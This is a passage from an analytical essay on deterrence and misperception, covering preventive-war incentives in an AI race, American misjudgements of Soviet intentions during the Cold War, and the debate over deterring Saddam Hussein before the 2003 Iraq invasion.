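The best answer to most of these doubts is that defence does not depend on knowing how a foreign leader thinks. An interceptor destroys a missile whether the person who launched it was mad, greedy or frightened. Advanced AI might find and repair software weaknesses before attackers use them, detect an engineered disease sooner, or coordinate air defences faster than any human staff. A country with a large enough lead would not need its rival to accept defeat, because the rival could do little harm by refusing. Defence would also protect against terrorist attacks and accidental launches, which threats do little to prevent. Payne argues for missile defence on much the same grounds.

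This reply removes the contradiction about a rival that cannot be deterred, if the defence is good enough. A defence against nuclear weapons would have to be nearly perfect, because a system that stopped 95 per cent of 400 warheads would still let 20 through, enough to destroy several large cities. A partial defence is much more valuable against cyberattacks and disease, because hospitals and power companies can recover from some successful attacks.

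The reply also supports some kinds of AI development more than others. A country can use AI to repair software, monitor disease and protect its infrastructure without trying to be first to superintelligence. Racing makes it safer only if these defences need a more capable system than a slower programme would produce in time. That may be true of cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model could find weaknesses first. But some defences also make attack easier. A country that could stop every missile could fire its own without fear of retaliation, so its rival would have reason to worry even if the country only meant to defend itself.

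### Before the superiority exists

A country that races for such a defence has to get through a period in which its rival can still do enormous damage and expects to lose that ability. Jervis considers war especially likely when a state thinks it could win now, sees little hope of a diplomatic settlement and expects its military position to get worse. He adds that a state may rationally fight even when it doubts it will win. In 1904 Japan's army gave itself an even chance of beating Russia and its navy expected to lose half its ships, but Japan attacked because its position was deteriorating and victory would increase its influence over its neighbours.

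Suppose an attack on American data centres would bring China an expected gain of 30 and an expected loss of 60. If Chinese leaders expect the present balance to last, they have no reason to attack. If they expect American superiority to leave them 50 worse off, attacking is worth −30 and waiting −50, so they attack. To prevent this, the United States would have to raise the expected loss from attacking above 80 before it had the superiority that might allow it to do so. Boasting about the coming lead would make an attack more likely, because waiting would look worse to Chinese leaders.

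History gives some reason to expect more patience than this. Zagare argues that states seldom jump through such "windows of opportunity", and the examples of 1904, 1914 and 1941 are well known because war followed. Burdette and Demelash also put the probability of a preventive war over AGI low in absolute terms. But a rival is patient because it fears the losses of war and thinks it can live with coming second, and deterrence could restrain such a rival. A rival that ignored those losses would be at its most dangerous in these months, before the defences meant to work regardless of its state of mind were finished.

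The leading country could try to persuade its rival to be patient by promising not to exploit its lead, but the rival would doubt the promise because the leader would soon be too strong to punish for breaking it. Fuerst (2010) writes in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* that scholars widely see this problem as a key reason for preventive wars. In an AI race, the promise would have to hold through changes of government and the arrival of capabilities nobody foresaw when it was made.

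## How the United States misread Soviet decision-making

Throughout the Cold War, American officials had to judge whether Soviet leaders were reckless, ambitious or frightened, much as their successors now judge China's leaders. Historians can check some of those judgements against declassified estimates and the testimony of retired Soviet officials. The worst American errors were about how many missiles Moscow had, why it built them and whether it expected to win a nuclear war. But Americans who doubted that Moscow would keep its treaties were right in at least one very serious case.

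### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite. Over the next three years, many American politicians came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The claim became an argument for higher military spending and a faster American missile programme.

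| Who made the estimate | Date it applied to | Soviet ICBMs expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 2 |
| Air Force, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 | 2 |
| CIA, early 1960 | End of 1960 | 36 | 2 |
| Intelligence agencies jointly, before 1961 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 4 |
| Intelligence agencies jointly, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 4 |
| Air Force, dissenting in September 1961 | Mid-1961 | About 50 | 4 |

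The 1960 figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the joint estimates, the earlier in *National Intelligence Estimate* and the later in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). According to another estimate from the office, Moscow stopped after four launchers for its first ICBM, all at one site.

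Moscow had sensible reasons not to deploy its first ICBM in large numbers. According to the September 1961 estimate, the missile was too cumbersome for this, and Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to wait for a better one. American analysts had mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, and politicians compared this with the number that the United States planned to deploy. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, did not tell Congress until January 1960 that he had an estimate of what Moscow would probably do.

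The Air Force could use the higher figures to argue for its own missiles, and Democrats could use them against a Republican president. The figures also suited the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, he told his son that the real number mattered less than making Americans believe in Soviet power. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the agencies' estimates contributed to the alarm but attributes it to other causes, including the impression that Soviet missiles and space flights had made since 1957.

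This error was more about capability than aims. Even in 1958, another *National Intelligence Estimate* from the Office of the Historian, which forecast Soviet missile programmes, maintained the judgement that Moscow did not intend to start a general war. The agencies also did not get every number wrong. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within reach of Western Europe, and new evidence strongly supported that figure.

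Nobody can say how many missiles the United States would have built without the alarm over a missile gap. It had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs by 1967, years after satellite photographs had disproved the gap. By then American analysts were making the opposite mistake, underestimating how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build in the later 1960s. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

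### Team B and the belief in victory

That underestimate helped critics argue that the CIA was too trusting. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside experts read the secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write a competing estimate. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the group, which was called Team B. Its members were known for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat, as Hines (1995) notes in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*. They concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war "could be fought and won". They also accused government analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that foreign leaders see and weigh things as the analysts do.

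Pipes made the argument publicly in a July 1977 *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". He argued that Soviet leaders saw war as a continuation of politics, and that a country which had survived the loss of about 20 million people in the Second World War might expect to survive another catastrophe. In Soviet thinking, he wrote, the country with better preparations and a superior strategy "could win and emerge a viable society" (quoted in Burr and Savranskaya 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). He did not call Soviet leaders irrational, but if he was right, the threat of mutual destruction might not deter them, because they would expect to suffer less damage than the Americans meant to inflict.

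The claim supported arguments against arms control and for spending on weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles and command posts. Pipes and two other Team B members, Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, later joined the Reagan administration. Team B was less isolated than its reputation suggests. The official estimate of December 1976 also said that Soviet military doctrine considered nuclear war winnable, and the armed forces' intelligence branches thought Moscow considered victory attainable. The State Department's intelligence bureau refused to describe Soviet aims in these terms.

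### What Soviet officials said afterwards

John Hines, a former army officer, had spent about nine years in the American defence bureaucracy and disliked how its analysts treated ambiguous evidence. In 1990 he began interviewing Soviet officials in Moscow. He used the interviews in his doctoral thesis and in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study that the contractor BDM produced for the Pentagon.

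The study's second volume contains interviews with 22 people from the Soviet side and seven Americans. The Soviet interviewees included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, and General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of its secret manual on strategy. Others had designed missiles, commanded rocket forces or supervised the arms industry for the Communist Party. The Americans included two former defence secretaries, Harold Brown and James Schlesinger.

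Hines tried to ask each witness the same questions and to interview them separately, and he went back to the best informed over several years. On each subject, he compared the Soviet answers with what American analysts and officials had believed, drawing on their publications, his interviews and declassified estimates from 1976 and 1983. As a further check, he used a restricted Soviet military journal and lectures that an Afghan colonel had copied down at the General Staff academy in the 1970s.

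Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which officers told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that an American first strike would probably kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. Brezhnev then had to press a button as part of a test launch of missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders never again took part in a military exercise involving nuclear weapons.

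Other testimony supports this. In 1968 the leading missile research institute told the Defence Ministry that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. In the early 1980s Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line against Washington, including possible nuclear strikes. Soviet experts responded by explaining what such strikes would do to Cuba's environment.

But Danilevich also gave evidence that supports Pipes. He said the General Staff buried the results of the 1972 study because they were bad for morale, and that later models used assumptions that made the destruction look smaller. Soviet planners counted their advantages in missiles and thought "we could win a nuclear war" by striking the Americans. Until the early 1980s, they accepted that the country might survive one. Burr and Savranskaya therefore go too far when they write that nobody in the leadership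 believed in survival. Pipes was right that planners, at least, believed in victory, but the testimony gives little evidence that this belief made Brezhnev willing to risk such a war.

The interviews corrected American views on several other subjects, and not always in the doves' favour.

| Subject | American view | Soviet testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear equality | Some analysts thought that Moscow accepted it | Moscow wanted superiority, because it thought an even balance was unstable |
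| Striking first | Officials disagreed about how likely it was | In the 1960s, commanders planned to strike if they saw an attack coming; later they prepared to launch once American missiles were in the air |
| Limited nuclear war | Some analysts thought that new Soviet missiles were meant for it | The General Staff doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited |
| Number of missiles | Military strategy determined it | Arms manufacturers had more influence over it than the General Staff |

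Soviet weapons could be a misleading guide to Soviet aims. At one time the Soviet Union fielded up to 12 types of ICBM. In 1969 its leaders met to choose between two new missiles and ended up building both. A factory director once asked the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, to take a few dozen missiles that the army did not need. Ustinov took them after the director asked, "How will we feed the workers?" American analysts who saw that Moscow had more missiles than silos concluded that it was preparing for a long nuclear war.

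Soviet analysts made a similar mistake about American silos. Soviet tests suggested that a nuclear explosion at ground level could disable a missile in a silo up to a kilometre away. When satellite photographs showed American silos standing close together under fairly light covers, the General Staff decided that Washington did not expect the silos to survive an attack and must mean to fire first. American planners preferred explosions in the air, which did more visible damage to silo doors, and so they underestimated how vulnerable Soviet commanders felt. When Moscow shortened its launch times so its missiles could escape destruction, many Americans thought it was preparing to strike first.

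### How far to trust the interviews

Akhromeev and his colleagues were describing events up to 25 years old, as their country was losing the Cold War or after it had lost. They had reason to present themselves as cautious, and army officers had reason to blame the arms industry for waste. Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office commissioned the study, was not persuaded that manufacturers had so much influence. Some witnesses also contradicted each other about basic facts. General Varfolomei Korobushin said the Soviet Union had installed Dead Hand, a system for launching its missiles automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Danilevich said it had abandoned the idea as too dangerous.

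Many of the records are notes or summaries, because witnesses disliked tape recorders. Hines also tried and failed to get useful documents from the Soviet defence and party archives for the years after 1960, so he could not check most of the testimony against minutes or orders. He was not a neutral observer, because in the early 1980s he had argued inside the Pentagon that Soviet generals wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons, a view his research largely vindicated. His superiors had cut his briefing to the Joint Chiefs of Staff to 12 minutes.

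The story about Brezhnev depends mainly on one witness, Danilevich. It is believable because Danilevich was standing nearby and volunteered other memories that were less flattering to the General Staff. Even so, Brezhnev might still have ordered a launch during a real attack, despite trembling at an exercise.

Hines thinks that the American errors had little effect on the arms race. Brown, Schlesinger and other senior officials often ignored the most alarming analysis, and Washington would have had to respond to such a large Soviet arsenal whatever its purpose. In his view, American restraint would probably not have slowed Soviet production much, because the manufacturers needed the work. His view counts against the claim that American threats caused the whole Soviet build-up, and it limits how much of the arms race the spiral model can explain. Hines worries more that a president might have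 acted on the errors within minutes in a severe crisis.

### The Soviet mistake of 1983

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began Operation RYaN, instructing its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Relations got much worse in 1983. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a programme of missile defence, and a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to Danilevich, these could reach vital parts of the Soviet Union in six minutes. That November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

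The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the secret evidence in 1990, and the government declassified its report in 2015. The board found that Soviet forces had reacted to NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise in unusual ways, including raising the alert level of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. It concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". It also criticised the intelligence agencies for judging in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

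Soviet witnesses disagree about how frightened officials in Moscow were. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, made the alarm public. Akhromeev told Hines that this account was a self-serving falsification and that the General Staff had not considered war imminent. Danilevich remembered great tension, especially in 1983, but no war scare among his colleagues. General Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeev, could recall no tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Vitalii Kataev, a party official, told Hines and colleagues that his department had treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty overnight.

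Historians also disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. Nate Jones, who obtained many of the declassified documents, thinks it created a real danger of nuclear war. Simon Miles, who has used archives from the Soviet Union's former allies, argues that Soviet commanders knew it was an exercise and that the two sides were not close to war. There is strong evidence of a general Soviet fear of American attack, but much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike that November, since nobody has produced a record of them discussing one.

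Even the Soviets' general fear of an American attack was a serious misreading, because Reagan was not planning one. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. Akhromeev told Hines that he had deeply distrusted American intentions until 1988, when he met the American chiefs of staff and found them thoughtful and responsible.

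### What the hawks got right

Soviet plans for a war in Europe were as aggressive as many hawks feared. Batenin told Hines and colleagues that Danilevich's manual covered operations across the whole continent, 1,200 kilometres to its western beaches. In the first operation, Soviet forces would advance 500 kilometres in five to seven days and lose half their tanks. Danilevich confirmed that some plans had called for an advance to the English Channel, though the General Staff later "limited our appetites". Soviet forces would have tried to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, and would have used their own first if they saw NATO preparing to launch.

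These plans assumed that NATO had attacked, so they are weak evidence that Moscow meant to start a war. NATO commanders still had to prepare for the advance, because the Soviet army could have carried it out unprovoked. Hines also thinks the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal emboldened Moscow to expand its influence elsewhere in the world, so Soviet leaders may have been both expansionist and afraid.

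The strongest evidence for the hawks' view of Soviet honesty is the secret biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and it was one of the three governments responsible for administering the treaty. Within about two years, Moscow had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid military research behind civilian work on vaccines and medicines. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

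In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected this and the following year accused Moscow of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had been responsible. Meselson then led an investigation in Sverdlovsk, which confirmed that the victims had breathed in anthrax carried by the wind from the laboratory.

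Meselson at first misjudged Soviet honesty, whereas Team B mainly misjudged Soviet aims. Someone could correctly see that Brezhnev dreaded nuclear war and still be wrong to trust his signature on the Biological Weapons Convention. Fear may even have encouraged the cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he toured their former facilities in 1991 and found no sign of one.

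The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so Moscow ran little risk of being caught violating it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed each side to inspect the other's bases, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under it. Moscow also broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, but it admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. American satellites had spotted the radar in 1983, but satellite images could not show whether a factory was making vaccines or growing anthrax for bombs.

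## How the United States misread Saddam Hussein

Inspections were also central to the dispute over Iraq. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, Saddam Hussein agreed to give up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under United Nations inspection. The inspectors destroyed a great deal, but Iraqi officials repeatedly lied to them, and the inspectors left in 1998. By 2002 nobody in Washington knew for certain what Saddam still had. President George W. Bush's administration argued that it could not rely on threats to restrain him, and it invaded in March 2003.

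American investigators then captured Iraqi files, recordings of Saddam's meetings, many of his ministers and eventually Saddam himself. Evidence from these sources makes it possible to judge separately the administration's beliefs about his weapons, his aims and his response to threats.

### The case that deterrence would fail

Bush told cadets at West Point in June 2002 that containment is "not possible when unbalanced dictators with weapons of mass destruction" can fire them on missiles or secretly give them to terrorists (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002). The idea became official strategy that September. In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the National Security Strategy, the White House contrasted rogue states with the Soviet Union, which it called a "generally status quo, risk-averse adversary". It expected deterrence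 to work less well on rulers who gambled with their people's lives and saw weapons of mass destruction as "weapons of choice". The United States would therefore strike first if necessary, even if it did not know when or where an enemy would attack.

In 2002, the Soviet Union looked much less threatening in hindsight than it had to Team B in 1976. Paul Wolfowitz, a former member of Team B, was now deputy defence secretary.

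Other speeches accused Saddam of expansionism and cheating, as well as of being unbalanced. In August 2002, Dick Cheney told veterans there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction and was amassing them to use against America and its allies (*Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, White House, 2002). Cheney also expected him to seek domination of the whole Middle East and thought that new inspections would bring only false comfort. In January 2003, Bush said that the "only possible explanation" for the weapons was "to dominate, intimidate, or attack", and that trusting in Saddam's "sanity and restraint" was not a strategy (*Excerpts from the State of the Union regarding Iraq*, White House, 2003).

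Kenneth Pollack, a former director for Gulf affairs at the National Security Council, made a more careful case in his 2002 book *The Threatening Storm*. *Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred* (Pollack, 2002) accepted that Saddam did not want to die but called him "unintentionally suicidal". Pollack thought Saddam misjudged his chances, ignored the possibility of disaster and surrounded himself with flatterers. The Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov, who visited Baghdad in 1991, had noticed that people who brought Saddam bad news could suffer badly for it. *A Last Chance to Stop Iraq* (Pollack, 2003) listed five foreign adventures that had nearly destroyed Saddam, from an attack on Iraq's Kurds in 1974 to a threatened attack on Kuwait in 1994.

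In this account, Saddam is instrumentally rational, because he wants to survive and acts on his beliefs. But so many of those beliefs are false that a threat that would deter a better-informed ruler might not deter him. Pollack also thought that if Saddam had a nuclear weapon, he would invade or blackmail his neighbours, believing that Washington would not dare to interfere.

In his book, he presented invasion as the "least bad" option, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted, and insisted that it would need a large force. He also compared waiting to Britain and France's hesitation in 1938. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books replied that those countries had been unprepared for war and unable to deter Hitler, whereas the United States was strong enough to be patient.

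### The argument over Saddam's wars

In *Can Saddam Be Contained?*, Mearsheimer and Walt (2002) argued that Saddam had started only two wars in about thirty years, each time because Iraq was vulnerable and its target looked weak. Before Saddam attacked Iran in 1980, Iran's new revolutionary government had encouraged Iraqi Kurds and Shia to revolt and had tried to assassinate senior Iraqi officials. By 1990 the war with Iran had ruined Iraq's economy. Kuwait refused to lend Iraq $10 billion or cancel its debts, and was pumping enough extra oil to lower the price of oil. When Saddam sounded out the American ambassador, April Glaspie, before invading Kuwait, she told him Washington had no opinion on the border dispute.

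Pollack drew on much the same history and came to the opposite conclusion.

| Event | Pollack | Mearsheimer and Walt |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iran, 1980 | Saddam wrongly thought that the new regime would collapse after one push | He made a limited attack on a stronger neighbour that was trying to overthrow him |
| Invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | He expected the Americans to fight and thought he would beat them | He had good reason to think that they would stay out |
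| Refusal to leave Kuwait, 1991 | He convinced himself that the coalition would not attack, or would lose | Many Western experts also expected a hard fight |
| No chemical attack on coalition troops, 1991 | He thought at first that he could win without one, and then the coalition advanced too fast | American nuclear threats deterred him |
| Troops sent towards Kuwait, 1994 | He took another nearly fatal gamble | He retreated when American reinforcements arrived |

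Pollack argues that in 1990 Saddam believed Washington was trying to deter him and invaded Kuwait anyway. His public evidence is that Saddam's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later said so, and that Iraq's best troops hurried to defend Kuwait's coast and borders, though any careful general might have sent them there. *Why the United States Should Not Attack Iraq* (Eland and Gourley, 2002) cites the political scientist Janice Gross Stein, who found American signals before the invasion "ambiguous and contradictory". Some officials denied any commitment to Kuwait while others promised to support the independence of the Gulf states. Saddam may have expected some American response, but nobody had told him that the United States would send half a million troops.

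On the eve of the 1991 war, the US secretary of state, James Baker, delivered a letter threatening the most severe consequences if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or carried out terrorist attacks on the United States. Saddam burned the oil fields and sent hit squads, which Pollack took as a sign that he was hard to deter. But Saddam did not use chemical weapons, the act most likely to bring a nuclear response. In September 2002 Pollack called it an open question whether Saddam would have used them if the ground war had been slower. By February 2003 Pollack accepted that fear of retaliation had probably stopped him.

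Saddam had gassed Iranians and Kurds, who could not reply in kind. Mearsheimer and Walt infer that he was brutal only to people who could not hurt him. They also point out that Condoleezza Rice wrote in 2000, before she became Bush's national security adviser, that any Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would be "unusable" because using them would bring "national obliteration".

The administration's plans relied on deterrence, even though its officials doubted that deterrence worked on hostile regimes. Jervis, in *Understanding the Bush Doctrine*, observed that they expected the overthrow of Saddam to discourage other such regimes, partly by giving America a reputation for opposing tyrants. Deterrence also works partly through reputation. Cheney's speech contained both ideas, calling containment impossible against dictators who might arm terrorists but also promising that anyone conspiring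 to harm America would face "a swift, a certain and a devastating response".

Officials could answer that threats would carry less weight after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because a dictator might secretly give a weapon to terrorists and hope to escape retaliation. Mearsheimer and Walt thought Saddam would see the danger in doing so. He would lose control of a weapon he had spent twenty years trying to get, religious extremists who despised him would have it, and Washington might destroy him on suspicion alone.

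### The weapons

Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN inspectors, led the Iraq Survey Group, the American team that searched the country after the invasion. His 2004 report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and had given up its biological weapons programme by the mid-1990s. The team found some old chemical shells but no sign of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. Pollack had repeated defectors' false claims of a crash effort to build a bomb after 1998. Mearsheimer and Walt (2003) had correctly written before the war, in *Keeping Saddam Hussein in a Box*, that Iraq had not rebuilt its nuclear programme.

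Some of the mistakes were avoidable. Cheney said that defectors, including Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, had revealed that Iraq was again seeking nuclear weapons. But Kamel had died in 1996, and in 1995 he had told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons but kept documents and designs.

But it was reasonable to be suspicious, though not to be certain. Before the 1991 war, American experts thought Iraq was at least five years from a nuclear weapon, and inspectors later found that it had been less than two years away. Iraq then hid documents about its weapons on a chicken farm until Kamel's defection in 1995. Jervis concluded soon after the invasion that the American and British governments seemed to have privately overestimated Iraq's weapons as well as publicly exaggerating them. In 2010 he wrote that no responsible analyst could have judged that the programmes had ended.

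Saddam's failure to prove that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction looked like evidence that it had them. Pollack asked who else on earth would not "turn his country inside out" to show that he had no weapons left. Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid gave one explanation to Kevin Woods's team, which interviewed captured officials for the US military's Iraqi Perspectives Project (2006). He said Saddam had told colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons, but had refused to remove all doubt because this might encourage Israel to attack. In 2004 Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his refusal to let inspectors in.

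Given those beliefs, ambiguity could be a sensible choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that proving Iraq was disarmed would do Saddam 30 units of harm by emboldening Iran and his enemies at home, and that an invasion would do him 100. If he thinks proof would lower the chance of invasion from 20 to 10 per cent, it would reduce his expected harm from invasion by only 10, less than the 30 that proof would do, so he keeps quiet. But if the chance would really fall from 90 to 10 per cent, the reduction would be 80, and his silence is a disastrous mistake.

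Saddam may also have thought that proving he had no weapons of mass destruction would change nothing. In *The Achilles Trap* (2024), the journalist Steve Coll uses the captured recordings to show that Saddam believed the CIA was almost all-knowing. He therefore assumed that Washington already knew he had no such weapons and was using the accusation as a pretext.

Not everyone accepts that the ambiguity was deliberate. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributes it more to officials who feared punishment for admitting earlier lies, and to a government that struggled to make its own employees cooperate with inspectors. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not document their destruction. This explanation fits the last months before the war better than a bluff, because by then Saddam was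 trying to persuade the inspectors that Iraq had disarmed.

Saddam's past lies made it almost impossible for him to prove that he had given up his banned weapons. American eavesdroppers heard one Iraqi officer tell another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions, and the United States presented this to the United Nations as evidence of concealment. Woods and colleagues concluded that the officers were probably trying to comply with the UN's demands. A country that had once hidden a banned AI project might find it equally hard to prove that it had stopped.

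### The aims

Duelfer's team found that Saddam wanted to outlast UN sanctions and then rebuild some of his weapons. His main reason was Iran. He also wanted to balance Israel and gain standing among Arab states, but the team judged these aims secondary. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from Iranian mass attacks in the 1980s, and that his arsenal had kept the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. Bush was therefore wrong that Saddam could only want such weapons to dominate, intimidate or attack.

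Saddam also feared his own people. Iraqi commanders told American interviewers that in 2003 he would not let them blow up bridges in the invaders' path, because he might need the bridges to move troops against a Shia uprising. This made sense for a ruler who remembered the revolts of 1991 and expected to survive another American attack, though to an outsider it looked like incompetence or madness.

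But besides being afraid, Saddam saw a chance to recover territory and convinced himself that the best case was likely. On 16 September 1980, six days before he invaded Iran, he assured his inner circle that Tehran would give up the eastern half of a disputed waterway, because otherwise there would be a war and Iran would lose. When al-Majid objected, Saddam reluctantly admitted that Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, might fight. This episode weakens Mearsheimer and Walt's account of a leader responding mainly to a threat.

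The recordings also contain evidence of much larger ambitions. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki found that Saddam repeatedly told associates that an Iraqi nuclear weapon could help the Arabs fight Israel. He argued that fear of nuclear retaliation would keep Israel from using its own bombs to stop a long conventional war for the land it had captured. This is close to the nuclear shield Pollack warned about. Pollack also reported that in October 2000 Saddam sent five divisions to western Iraq, apparently planning to move them through Syria to the Golan Heights.

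Many of the remarks about Israel date from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Iraq was stronger, and the plan needed help from other Arab states. Saddam was also speaking to subordinates who seldom dared to contradict him, so some of the remarks may have been boasts. The evidence about his later intentions is also limited, because Duelfer's team found no written plan for reviving the weapons and relied partly on what his aides understood him to want. He could have wanted both protection and an opportunity for conquest, the mixture of greed and insecurity that Glaser describes.

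The administration wrongly treated Saddam's ambition as his only motive and as proof of an active weapons programme. Jervis attributes part of this mistake to the belief that a government that is brutal at home will also try to dominate its neighbours, which is true in many cases but far from all.

### The response to threats

The captured records contain evidence for both sides of the pre-war argument. Duelfer's report includes a transcript from January 1991 in which Saddam orders officials to ready chemical and biological warheads and discusses how an attack could go ahead if he were out of contact. This supports Pollack's account of a secret missile unit with orders to strike Israel if the coalition marched on Baghdad. Pollack pointed out that nobody outside Iraq knew of the orders, so they could not have deterred anyone and must have been meant for revenge. But Saddam kept the warheads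 for an emergency and did not fire them while his army was losing in Kuwait.

One of Mearsheimer and Walt's arguments was that an undeterrable Saddam would have used his weapons of mass destruction on the American forces that bombed Iraq throughout the 1990s. This argument failed when the war revealed that he no longer had any. For the same reason, his failure to use them during the 2003 invasion is not evidence that he could be deterred, or that he would have held back when his regime was about to fall.

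Saddam badly misread the threat of invasion. *Understanding Saddam*, in The National Interest, argues that American intentions were clear, but that an isolated leader with fixed ideas did not find the threats credible. Convincing such a ruler that he is in mortal danger may take a larger army than overthrowing him. According to Debs and Monteiro, Saddam hoped that France or Russia would prevent an attack and that, if they failed, American casualties would turn the public against the war. Woods and colleagues found that officials had misled him about Iraq's weapons and forces because they were afraid to tell him the truth, so Pollack was right about how Saddam received bad news.

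Saddam might still have heeded a threat to destroy him if he invaded Kuwait again. He could have complied by keeping his army at home, as he did after retreating in 1994. In 2003, however, Washington demanded that he hand over or account for weapons he no longer had, and many American officials wanted him gone whatever he did, so he had much less reason to think that complying would save him.

Saddam could probably be deterred when a threat was unmistakable and he was willing to do what was needed to avoid it. Eland and Gourley note that in 1991 he kept his best units out of the fighting to protect himself, which suggests how much he valued his own survival. But a leader this badly informed might stumble into a war he would have avoided with better advice. His record justified clear warnings and strong forces near Kuwait, but it did not show that only an invasion could restrain him. Nobody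 can know how much a nuclear weapon would have increased his confidence.

### Whether the American decision was rational

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that the invasion can be explained without irrationality on either side. In their theory, a government that can detect a rival building a nuclear weapon can credibly threaten to attack before the weapon is finished, so the rival doesn't start, however much power the weapon would bring. If the government can't detect such work, the rival may be tempted to build in secret, and the government may attack to avoid being surprised by a finished weapon. War becomes more likely as information gets worse, and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the losses from attacking.

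Suppose an Iraqi bomb would do the United States 1,000 units of harm and a war would do it 50. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of a secret programme that only a war would stop is above 5 per cent. If the war would do 300 units of harm, the chance has to be above 30 per cent. An AI project may be easier to hide than a uranium plant, which makes suspicion of a secret programme more worrying for relations with China. But a war with China would do the United States far more harm than Washington expected from a war in Iraq.

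Debs and Monteiro think the attacks of September 2001 explain the war's timing, because they made American leaders distrust their intelligence agencies and worry more about unlikely disasters. Pollack told The Irish Times, in *Are the US terrified of nuclear exchanges with Iraq?*, that before the attacks Washington had considered the idea of an invasion ridiculous. Debs and Monteiro describe the war as an application of the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Cheney, which treats terrible events as certain even if their probability is only 1 per cent. They accept that their approach cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much.

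Debs and Monteiro's main opponent, David Lake, partly accepts this kind of explanation but thinks that bias and self-delusion caused the war. As they summarise his argument, Washington failed to get the best information about what the war would cost and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. Saddam misjudged American resolve and sent confusing signals because he was addressing Iran, Israel and his own population as well as Washington. Debs and Monteiro reply that he had sent such signals for more than a decade without causing an invasion. Duelfer and Dyson (2011) side with Lake on the larger point, arguing in *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* that neither government would have chosen the conflict if it had been fully informed about the other.

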